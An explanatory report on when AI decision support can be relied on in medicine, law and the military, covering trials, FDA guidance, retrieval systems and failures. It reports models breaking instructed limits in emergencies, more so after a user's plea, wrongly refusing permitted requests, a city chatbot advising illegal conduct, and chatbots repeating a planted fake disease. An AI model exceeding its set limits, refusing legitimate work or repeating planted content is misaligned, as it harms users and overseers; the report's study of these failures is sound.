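Trials of diagnosis have produced a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians GPT-4 alongside their usual resources and others only the usual resources. The 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial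 on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without, but they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments across many fields. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved a modern language model.

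Some doctors and investors have concluded from such results that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, or than physicians directing AI, at five fundamental cognitive tasks in medicine. Epocrates reports on a four-author article that makes this argument. One author runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

The trials do not support replacing doctors, because in most of them the doctor and the model received the same written case. The doctor could not examine the patient or ask another question, so she had no extra human context to contribute. In a clinic, b would include every case in which she saw that the patient was struggling to breathe but the notes did not mention it. The model scored well on the written cases, but it depends on someone to gather the facts in them. These experiments are therefore a poor test of whether experts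 can supply missing facts, though they are good for testing whether experts notice errors.

### Do experts lose their skills?

Experts who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to check it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

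The study covered 1,443 procedures and did not assign them at random, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. The AI also analysed live images rather than giving written advice. But a doctor who gets used to seeing a box around each growth may well search less carefully when there is no box.

Korom and colleagues saw signs of the opposite in Nairobi. Over the study, the share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see AI Consult's alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. The officers who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out, or at least to write notes that did not trigger it. Taking the tool away afterwards would have shown whether they had become better clinicians, but Penda did not do this.

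Managers may face a similar risk. Researchers at the University of Bath argue that heavy use of generative AI could erode the practical wisdom managers build through experience and dealing with people. Their paper is an argument about how this could happen, while an experiment with management students gives some idea of how a chatbot might affect a decision about staff.

### The drivers who switched off the app

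MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes the experiment. MBA students imagined managing Amazon delivery drivers who were switching off a compulsory app that tracked speeding, hard braking and phone use. The drivers found the app invasive and inaccurate, and complained that it gave them no chance to explain the circumstances. They also faced strict deadlines.

Some students had to consult ChatGPT before proposing three solutions, while others had to rely on their own experience. Those who consulted ChatGPT were about twice as likely to propose more control, such as punishing drivers, installing cameras or encouraging drivers to report one another. The other students more often suggested listening to the drivers, negotiating with them or reviewing their workload.

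Students who consulted ChatGPT favoured control even when it had suggested gentler options, so its advice alone cannot explain their choice. The researchers think that using ChatGPT encouraged a detached, analytical way of thinking. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group that consulted a search engine or a colleague, so seeking any outside advice might have had the same effect. The experiment also tested only students, on one imaginary dispute.

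ChatGPT's own advice can lean the same way. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How ChatGPT Can and Can’t Help Managers Design Better Job Roles* describes a simulation about a warehouse worker who was missing deadlines. When given only a general request for strategies, ChatGPT tended to try to fix the worker, for example with time-management training. It also suggested time and motion studies. A manager who knows the warehouse might first ask whether the deadlines were possible.

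### Which working arrangements helped?

*Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to decide before seeing it. A Duke University team tested software that looks for swelling and small bleeds on brain scans. The software helped expert radiologists but raised false alarms, so one team member recommends in *Time* that radiologists read the scan carefully first and then use the software as a second opinion.

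The evidence for having experts form an opinion before they see the advice is weaker with language models. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and Chen) compared the two orders with 70 clinicians. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician went first and 75% with conventional resources. In both orders, the system then compared the two opinions and showed where they disagreed, which may have mattered more than who went first.

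In the trial, the AI's second opinion also often repeated the clinician's diagnoses, even though it had instructions to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. A safer design would hide the doctor's answer from the model until both had given their diagnoses.

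Penda's first version of AI Consult gave feedback only when officers asked for it, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The later version checked every visit but interrupted only for serious concerns. In testing, officers began to ignore alerts when there were too many. Physicians still found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of the visits where the tool's last signal on the diagnosis was green, meaning no concern.

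Experts need time to think about the advice and to change the plan. Penda originally considered checking the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check earlier. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it, their estimates were further off under time pressure. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Want Better GenAI Results?* reports that Renée Richardson Gosline of MIT has found that slowing people down at the right points makes their work with AI more accurate.

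Doctors who meet the patient may be less inclined to copy a model's assessment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which a chatbot called PreA assessed some patients before their consultations. An analysis of the doctors' notes could not reliably distinguish these consultations from the others. Wholesale copying would probably have produced a detectable difference, but similar notes do not prove that the doctors thought independently.

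In the earlier Penda study, AI Consult had its largest effect on history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, or 25% after adjusting for differences between patients, clinics and officers. Penda had set the tool to show a red alert when vital signs such as temperature or blood pressure were missing. The model could not take a child's temperature, but while the child was still in the room, it could alert the officer that the reading was missing.

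## Where does decision-support research draw the limits of use?

Penda's AI Consult was meant only to check clinical officers' notes during a visit and flag possible mistakes. Decision-support researchers have mostly studied narrow tools like this. Since the 1970s they have asked which decisions a computer can help with, how much of the work it should take over, and what happens when people use it in ways its designers didn't intend.

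### Three ideas from before language models

In 1971 the management researchers Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton sorted managers' decisions by how much structure they have. A structured decision follows a procedure that someone can write down, such as reordering stock when it falls below a set level. In an unstructured decision, such as planning a research programme, nobody can fully specify in advance which information matters, what the options are or how to choose between them. Many decisions fall between the two. A computer can make structured decisions by itself, but for the rest it can only support a manager's judgement. Gorry and Scott Morton expected more decisions to become structured as people learned to spell out their reasoning.

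A chatbot's good answer to a structured question, such as whether ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, is little evidence of how well it will advise someone on an unstructured decision, such as whether to confront a controlling partner.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens described automation as a matter of degree, using a ten-point scale. The computer gives no help at level 1, suggests one option at level 4, acts unless a person vetoes it in time at level 6, and decides and acts without human involvement at level 10. They divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting, each of which can be automated to a different level. For example, a hospital might have software collect every test result automatically but only list possible treatments. They advised designers to consider how each level affects people, including their alertness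 and skills, as well as how reliable the system is and how much harm its errors could do.

Expert systems, which applied hundreds of rules drawn from specialists, could give dangerous advice on problems outside their field, a failure engineers call brittleness. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, did about as well as specialists at choosing antibiotics for meningitis. But in 1984 the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that for a patient with cholera bacteria in the gut, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die first from the dehydration cholera causes.

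A modern language model would almost certainly mention fluids, but its limits are harder to find than MYCIN's, because a poor answer to an unfamiliar problem can read as well as a good answer to a familiar one.

### What changes with a general chatbot

*Large language models present new questions for decision support* (Handler, Larsen and Hackathorn, 2024) argues that the field has concentrated on tools built for narrow problems, while a language model can support almost any kind of decision. It groups the questions this raises under three stages of decision-making described by the economist Herbert Simon: collecting evidence, considering alternatives and making a choice.

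When a pharmacist enters drug names into an interaction checker, the program compares them with a fixed list and returns one of a known set of warnings. A chatbot, by contrast, accepts whatever evidence the user thinks to type, and it can propose options that no designer reviewed. Its recommendation may depend on an unstated judgement about which risk is worse.

The user can also change what a chatbot does by rewording the request, for example by asking for a verdict instead of a list of possibilities. *Who Does What?* (2026) reviews 113 papers and describes 17 roles that people give language models in decision-making. When the researchers tried these roles on real diagnostic cases, the choice of role could change both the model's output and the decision. A hospital that tests a model as a critic of doctors' diagnoses therefore cannot assume the same results when doctors ask it for a diagnosis.

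*LLM-Assisted Augmented Intelligence for Context-Aware Decision Support*, by Smirnov, Ponomarev and colleagues, treats context as a core requirement. People rarely know all their constraints and preferences at the start, so the system should first clarify the task through conversation, then generate options, and then evaluate them, giving reasons. The person makes the final decision and is responsible for it. The paper proposes this design without testing it in a trial, but it identifies a step, clarifying the task, that general chatbots often skip when they answer a vague question straight away.

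### A framework for military commanders

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has published a framework for commanders considering AI decision support. The conference version, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), asks whether people understand what the system is for, whether its data support its conclusions, and how well the operator and the machine work together.

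Their example of a problem with scope is a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If trained on Houston, it may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They also worry about language-model products marketed as something like an all-purpose "battle buddy", which can identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a drone. Developers would struggle to test every use of such a product, and its conversational style encourages operators to try untested ones.

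Good data are especially hard to get for predictions about people. Weather forecasters have enormous numbers of measurements and well-understood physical laws, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Someone predicting uprisings has a few hundred past cases at most, and social media posts are a poor guide to what people will do. In war, the enemy also tries to hide information or plant false information.

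The wording of a result affects how an operator understands it. Probasco and colleagues contrast the statement "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs. The second wording makes it natural for a commander to ask how many cases there were and whether those countries were similar to the current one. If unrest followed in nine of ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

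They recommend five precautions:

- Commanders should set criteria for when and where units may use a system, and withdraw it when conditions change.
- Operators should have training and, if the system supports lethal decisions, pass an examination.
- Units should requalify often, since both the software and the surroundings change.
- Each unit should have an officer responsible for AI safety.
- That officer should record errors and harms, and the military should make at least some of the reports public.

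All five concern people and organisations rather than software. They resemble how armed forces already manage weapons and accidents, which makes them practical, but the paper offers no evidence that they reduce mistakes with AI.

### Can a doctor check the reasons in time?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets all four of these criteria:

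1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current interpretation. The agency issued it on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance does not bind companies, but it describes which products the agency expects to regulate.

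To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. A language model can produce reasons for a recommendation, but Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that such reasons may not reflect how the model reached it. A doctor therefore needs something she can check herself, such as a test result or a passage in a guideline.

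The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test to predict the risk of future heart trouble, but a program that uses the same information to predict heart trouble in the next 24 hours remains a device under its oversight. The guidance makes a similar distinction between recommending care for chronic low back pain and for acute back pain after an injury.

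The 2026 revision changed the FDA's reasoning for the limit on urgent decisions more than the limit itself. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency used to discuss this limit under the third criterion and now places it under the fourth. It still has not defined "time-critical". An article in the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care contexts, which makes it hard for developers to know in advance whether the limit applies to their product.

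Software that fails the test is not banned, but it may need authorisation as a device, which usually means the developer has to show it is safe and effective. An automated defibrillator, for example, analyses a collapsed person's heart rhythm and tells a passer-by whether to give a shock, although the passer-by has neither the time nor the knowledge to check. People can reasonably rely on it because it does one narrow job and its maker has tested it thoroughly.

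Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers also counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Covington notes that the guidance otherwise focuses on tools for professionals and contains little about consumer products. General chatbots have mostly gone unregulated because their makers state that the chatbots are not for medical advice.

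### Can instructions keep a model on the permitted side?

A company might try to stay within the exemption by telling a language model what it may not do. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this with 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation, and that it could support a professional's judgement but must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, especially in an emergency. In each of five scenarios, which they ran five times, they asked first about preventive care and then about an emergency such as cardiac arrest, anaphylaxis or an opioid overdose.

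Both models' final answers on preventive care followed the rules. In the emergencies, all 25 of GPT-4's answers and 13 of Llama-3's 25 broke them. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance made no difference to the overall rates. When the user then pleaded, "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do", the examples seemed to make Llama-3 worse. It broke the rules in 36% of its answers without the examples and 76% with them.

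Weissman and colleagues judged all of the advice clinically appropriate, which is hard to accept. Some of it plainly was appropriate, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, but the Llama-3 recommendations they selected include aspirin for an overdose, for anaphylaxis and for an acute stroke. Aspirin treats neither an overdose nor anaphylaxis, and it can be dangerous in a stroke until a scan has ruled out bleeding.

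The naloxone example also shows a problem with the rule itself. If someone has stopped breathing and naloxone is in the room, that person could die because a model followed its instructions and offered only general information. Public health campaigns teach bystanders to give naloxone, but the FDA has no separate category for software that advises them.

The study covers two old models and tested only written instructions, so newer models may follow such instructions better. It also used the FDA's 2022 guidance. The 2026 version allows a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but it still excludes urgent decisions, so the emergency answers would still fall outside its limits.

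### Six conditions for relying on the advice

This research, together with the evidence on missing facts and expert review, suggests six boundary conditions. A person can reasonably rely on a language model's recommendation when all of them hold:

- Tested scope: someone has tested the system on this task, with similar people and in similar circumstances.
- Information present: the input includes the facts that could change the recommendation and makes clear which error would be worse.
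- Checkable output: a person can find out whether the recommendation is sound before acting on it.
- Time to check: that person can finish checking and change the plan while the change can still help.
- Reversible error: if the advice is wrong, someone will notice and can undo the damage.
- Named decision-maker: a particular person makes the decision and knows that it is theirs.

Jadad (2025), in *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most*, treats the ability to check a model's output as the most important consideration. Programmers can run tests on code that a model has written, but a company that enters a new market on a model's advice may learn the result only after it has spent the money. As a remedy, Jadad proposes a long series of prompts meant to make the person and the model challenge each other. The evidence for it is weak, because he tried it on three invented business ventures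 and was both the human partner and the judge.

Strength on one condition can partly make up for weakness on another. The defibrillator's user has no time to check, but its maker has tested it very thoroughly for one task. If an error does little harm and is easy to notice, such as a bland soup recipe, the other conditions hardly matter.

The table applies the conditions to three decisions.

| | Discharge letter | Chest pain at midnight | Commander's choice of action |
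|---|---|---|---|
| Tested scope | Yes, if the hospital has tested the system on its own letters | Doubtful, since most tests use written cases | No, if the system is an all-purpose assistant |
| Information present | Mostly, in the medical record | No examination or heart tracing | Partly, and some of it may be enemy deception |
| Checkable output | Yes, against the record | Not by the patient | Fuel and distances, but not the enemy's response |
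| Time to check | Usually | No | Sometimes |
| Reversible error | Often, if someone notices before the patient takes a wrong dose | Not if the advice is to wait | Rarely, once the attack has begun |
| Named decision-maker | The doctor who signs the letter | The patient, perhaps alone | The commander |

A discharge letter tells the patient and the family doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. The FDA includes software that helps a professional assemble discharge papers among its examples of exempt products, provided that it meets the other criteria. Drafting such a letter is well within a language model's limits of use if the doctor checks the draft properly. She can spot a wrong dose by comparing the letter with the prescription, but omissions are harder to catch. If the letter leaves out a blood thinner the hospital has just stopped, she has to go back through the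 record to notice. She may not have time to do that if she has forty letters to sign before her shift ends, even though no single letter is urgent.

Someone alone with chest pain at midnight cannot check a chatbot's advice. Following advice to go to hospital can still be within the limits of safe use, because a needless ambulance trip does far less harm than a missed heart attack. Advice to stay at home can be unsafe to follow, even from the same chatbot with the same facts.

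If a commander asks a language model for three ways to capture a bridge, the model may suggest a route that the staff have overlooked. Officers can check the route's distances and fuel requirements against maps and tables, but they cannot check a claim that one plan has a 70% chance of success, because that depends on what the enemy decides to do. The commander also cannot wait for every fact. Probasco and colleagues mention General Colin Powell's rule of thumb that a commander needs at least 40% of the information but, when time is short, should not wait for more than 70%. A commander who follows this rule will always decide with facts missing, so the software should show which facts are missing.

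A named commander does little good if the organisation leaves nobody time to decide. Probasco and colleagues cite a 2024 report in *+972 Magazine* about Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems. The report describes extensive human oversight before October 2023 and a policy change afterwards, when staff stopped reviewing cases one by one. If the report is accurate, a change in working practice was enough to take a decision-support tool outside its limits.

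### When should a system pass the case on?

When the conditions do not hold, a system can decline to make a recommendation and pass the case to a person, which researchers call abstention. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. A machine should reject a character when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the loss from having a person look at it.

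The same rule works for triage. As before, p is the chance of an emergency, R is the cost ratio and an unnecessary trip counts as 1. Let d be the cost of asking a nurse. If the nurse always gets the answer right, passing the case on is best when

d / R < p < 1 − d.

Suppose R is 10 and the penalty for asking the nurse is 0.3. The system should consult her when the chance of an emergency is between 3% and 70%. Below that range it can recommend staying at home, and above it the system should send the patient straight to hospital. If the only nurse is busy and the penalty rises to 0.8, the range shrinks to between 8% and 20%. Once the penalty passes about 0.91, the system should never wait for her. These numbers are invented, but they show why "please consult a professional" is a poor answer when nobody is available, as may happen at midnight. The system still has to advise the patient what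 to do in the meantime.

The rule needs a value for R, and users rarely supply one. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether six small models, the kind an organisation might run on its own computers, detect when such a value is missing. They took 200 cases from 20 public datasets in fields such as medicine, finance and education. One case described a student who had failed every course, and the model had to decide whether to offer academic support. The complete version set a penalty of 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then dropped out. In an incomplete version, the researchers replaced the penalty for unnecessary support with an irrelevant sentence saying that the intervention took about 45 minutes. The correct response was to estimate the chance of dropping out, name the missing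 penalty and make no decision.

Without training or instructions to reason, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of the problems. Half of the problems were complete, so always answering "nothing is missing" would have scored 50%. The models must therefore have misjudged many complete problems too, or failed to give a usable answer. Asking them to reason step by step, or showing them a worked example, helped the larger models, but no score exceeded 87%. After training on such problems, the models scored 85% to 99.7%.

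The trained models were less good at making the decision once they had all the information, applying the costs wrongly in 12% to 27% of the complete problems. Yamin and colleagues therefore used two models, one to check whether anything was missing and another to decide the complete cases. This arrangement gave the best overall results for five of the six models, handling 88% to 99% of problems correctly. A hospital could do the same by having one program check a request for missing information before another is allowed to answer it.

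These problems were much simpler than most real ones. Each had two possible actions and two numerical costs, and the only information that could be missing was a cost. Someone asking about chest pain may leave out a symptom, a medicine and how much risk they will accept. The researchers also measured whether each decision followed from the model's own probability estimate, so a model could score well even if that estimate was bad.

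### Recognising a limit without refusing too much

A request can include every necessary fact and still be outside what a system can do. Asking the model how confident it is does not help much in identifying such requests, because models in the triage tests were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Developers can instead describe the system's limits to the model.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *What the LLM Should Not Say*, tested two language models with software for electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity in the brain through sensors on the scalp. Their device has seven sensors, all towards the back of the head. A general language model may describe EEG well and still recommend a measurement that needs sensors at the front. The researchers gave the models documents describing the device, the analyses its software can run and the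 conclusions its results can support. They then asked 36 questions, some of them designed to draw out answers that went beyond those limits.

The models correctly judged whether and how far the system could meet a request 58.3% of the time with only a general prompt about EEG, and 79.2% of the time with the full description of the system's limits. The share of completely correct answers, with no missing facts or false claims, rose from 26.4% to 66.7%.

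The description also reduced the share of requests that the models wrongly refused, among those the system could meet, from 27.8% to 8.3%. Measuring only false claims would miss this improvement, since a system that refuses every request makes no false claims. Needless refusals can also do harm. If a chatbot won't explain a medicine leaflet, the reader may turn to a worse source, and a clinician who keeps getting refusals may stop using a tool that could have caught a mistake.

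In a test by Weissman and colleagues, Llama-3 began to give specific preventive advice in a few answers, then replaced it with "Sorry I can't help you with this request right now." The researchers counted these answers as following the rules, but the user did not learn what was wrong with the request or whom to ask instead.

The EEG results come from a company testing its own product on its own questions, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment elsewhere, preferably with a clinical system. The models did slightly better on a strict measure of safe answers when given only the descriptions of the device and its software than when given the full set of documents. Xu and colleagues suggest that a system should fetch only the passages relevant to each question.

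## Does a vetted knowledge base make the advice safe?

The models in the EEG test did better once they had documents written for the task. Hospitals, legal publishers and governments have built much larger systems on the same idea. Experts assemble, check and update a collection of documents or rules, called a vetted knowledge base, and developers set up a model to answer from it. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, with the search limited to that collection instead of the web.

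If medical advice changes, an editor can replace one document instead of waiting for a company to train a new model. The answer can also cite a passage that the reader can check.

### Following one question through the system

Suppose a maternity clinic builds such a system and a patient types, "I'm 22 weeks pregnant and my back hurts. Can I take ibuprofen?"

The clinic's staff have to choose the sources and record their dates long before the patient asks her question. The typical failure at this stage is a missing or outdated document. In October 2020 the FDA changed its warning about ibuprofen and similar painkillers, advising women to avoid them from about week 20 of pregnancy instead of week 30. If the staff had left a 2019 leaflet in the collection, the system could tell this patient that she had another eight weeks before she needed to avoid these drugs.

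Software then splits the documents into passages and indexes each one as a vector, a list of numbers designed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) used passages of about 400 tokens (words or parts of words), each overlapping the next by 64. Splitting can separate a rule from its exception. For example, one passage may recommend ibuprofen for back pain while the warning about pregnancy is in another.

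When the question arrives, the software converts it into a vector too and looks for the passages closest to it. A common measure is cosine similarity,

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|),

where q is the question's vector and d the passage's. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. But a similar passage may still be the wrong one. Advice on taking ibuprofen while breastfeeding shares many words with this patient's question and does not answer it.

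The model receives the question with the retrieved passages, but it may overlook the relevant one, misinterpret it, or rely on its training instead. For example, if a passage lists the stages of pregnancy at which a short course of a drug can be acceptable, the model might repeat that a short course can be acceptable but leave out the stages.

Some systems have a person or a second program compare each statement in the answer with its source. This can catch statements that the model made up, but it will not catch an error copied from the old leaflet, because an answer of "30 weeks" matches the leaflet.

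### Which step fails most?

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine the steps separately. GPT-4o and a small Llama 3.1 model answered 200 questions, half from real patients and half resembling medical licensing exams, with and without retrieval. The collection used for retrieval was only partly vetted, since it included Wikipedia and the research database PubMed as well as guidelines and textbooks.

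The software fetched 16 passages for each question, but on average only 22% of them, three or four, were relevant. Together, the 16 passages supported only a third of the statements a correct answer needed. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages and Llama just over a quarter. Most of the passages each model cited were irrelevant.

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. Factual accuracy fell by up to 6% and completeness by up to 5%. The experts agreed only moderately about whether statements were true, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but there was no sign of the expected improvement.

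Filtering out irrelevant passages before the model saw them helped, as did rewriting the question to improve the search. With both changes, Llama's scores on two difficult sets of exam questions rose by 12% and 8.2%, and GPT-4o's by 3.4% and 6.6%. A clinic that connects a chatbot to a large medical library may therefore gain little unless it also works on the search.

### How much does retrieval help?

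Most studies are more favourable. Vollmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of biomedical studies with a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 (95% interval 1.19 to 1.53) in favour of retrieval. If a model answered 60% of questions correctly without retrieval, an odds ratio of 1.35 would raise that to about 67%.

Their own experiment used a single 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer. In July 2026 they asked five models 50 questions, each with and without passages from the guideline. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each answer with a reference answer, without being shown which answers had used the guideline. It flagged hallucinations (false or invented claims) and rated accuracy from 1 to 5.

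| | Answers with a hallucination, without guideline | Answers with a hallucination, with guideline | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 0.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 0.36 |

The gains in accuracy for GPT-5 and DeepSeek could be due to chance, partly because those models already scored near the top of the scale. Hallucinations fell sharply for all five models. Retrieval also shortened the answers from an average of 484 words to 264, which left less room for mistakes, but the benefit remained after adjustment for length.

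Three surgeons also rated the answers, and their scores showed a similar improvement. But 98.5% of the time they could tell which answers had used the guideline, so they may have expected those answers to be better. A language model acting as judge may have the same bias. The firmest evidence is therefore the retrieval records, in which the right passage was among the five retrieved for 92% of the questions.

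The test also suited retrieval unusually well. Every question came from the guideline, so the knowledge base always contained the answer. The instructions called for official recommendation grades where possible, which a model without the guideline could often only guess. The guideline dates from March 2021, so an answer could match it and still be behind current practice.

These conditions probably explain much of the difference from Kim and colleagues' results. Finding the right page is much easier in one guideline than in millions of research papers. When Vollmer and colleagues gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, it scored 4.96 out of 5 with no hallucinations, so some of the remaining errors came from retrieval.

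Smaller models seem to gain the most from retrieval. *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance* reports this pattern for questions about joint and autoimmune diseases. The best diagnostic score with retrieval was 72%, but another model reached 71% without it. A hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers has a stronger reason to use retrieval than one that already pays for a leading model, at least for accuracy.

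The pooled analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* found that systems with added help ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for models alone. Even with help, the first choice was wrong in nearly half of cases. The help included extra training and software agents as well as retrieval, so the difference cannot be attributed to retrieval alone.

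### Legal research tools

Legal publishers had some of the best libraries available, with full collections of judgments and statutes that their editors had maintained for decades. When they added language models, some made strong promises, such as LexisNexis's advertisement of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Read narrowly, this means only that the linked cases exist, but a lawyer also needs to know whether a case supports the claim and is still good law.

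Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 questions to three of these tools between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained something false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked proper support. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

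| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Ask Practical Law AI had the most tightly controlled library, containing only articles by the publisher's own lawyers. The library was too narrow for the tool to fully answer most questions. Nearly half of the full answers it did give were wrong.

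Few of the errors would have been obvious to a hurried reader. Lexis+ AI described a California decision on searching cars as good law and cited the case that had overturned it as support. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided on one issue. It also repeated rules from overruled cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that a safety feature was removing citations to cases marked as bad law after the model had already used their content. That would have hidden the sources of the least reliable claims.

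Some of the questions contained false assumptions or tested known weaknesses, so lawyers' everyday error rates may have been lower. The publishers have also changed their products since 2024, so these figures are no substitute for testing the current versions. But the difficulty with overruled cases applies to medicine too. A library may need to keep old guidelines for reference, and the software then has to track which document replaced which.

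### New York's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners with city rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud service and drew on more than 2,000 official web pages. By the following spring, two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, had found it recommending illegal conduct. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot* reports that it advised landlords how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and told employers they could take a share of workers' tips.

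Magesh and colleagues describe a weakness that could explain the advice about vouchers. A model trained on far more text about a general rule than about a local exception may follow the general rule even when the retrieved passage states the exception. Landlords may refuse housing vouchers in many parts of the United States, but not in New York City. That weakness would not explain the advice about tips, since federal law also forbids employers to keep them. Without a record of what the chatbot retrieved, nobody outside the project can tell whether the search or the model caused the error.

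In April 2024, the Associated Press article *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city had decided to keep the chatbot online. Officials had strengthened the warning on its page, which now called the chatbot "a beta product" (THE CITY, 2024). The warning also told users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal advice, so a shopkeeper who followed it would still have had to read the official page.

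An audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026) still found that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would end it, citing a cost of around half a million dollars. The city had not yet set a date to take it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to* (2026), but VICE has since described it as gone.

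### An invented disease

Retrieval from official sources still produces errors, and a system that accepts any source may also draw on invented claims, because anyone can publish them. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would repeat it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that no other scientist has reviewed.

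The bixonimania papers contained plenty of clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated outright that it was made up. Even so, Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *Nature* that by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", while Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, which can lead a model to assume the disease is real, but others came from questions that mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

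One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), went online on 6 May 2024. The April answers must therefore have relied on the blog posts or the other preprint, so very little planted text was enough to influence them. The website withdrew the paper as fabricated almost two years later, on 10 April 2026.

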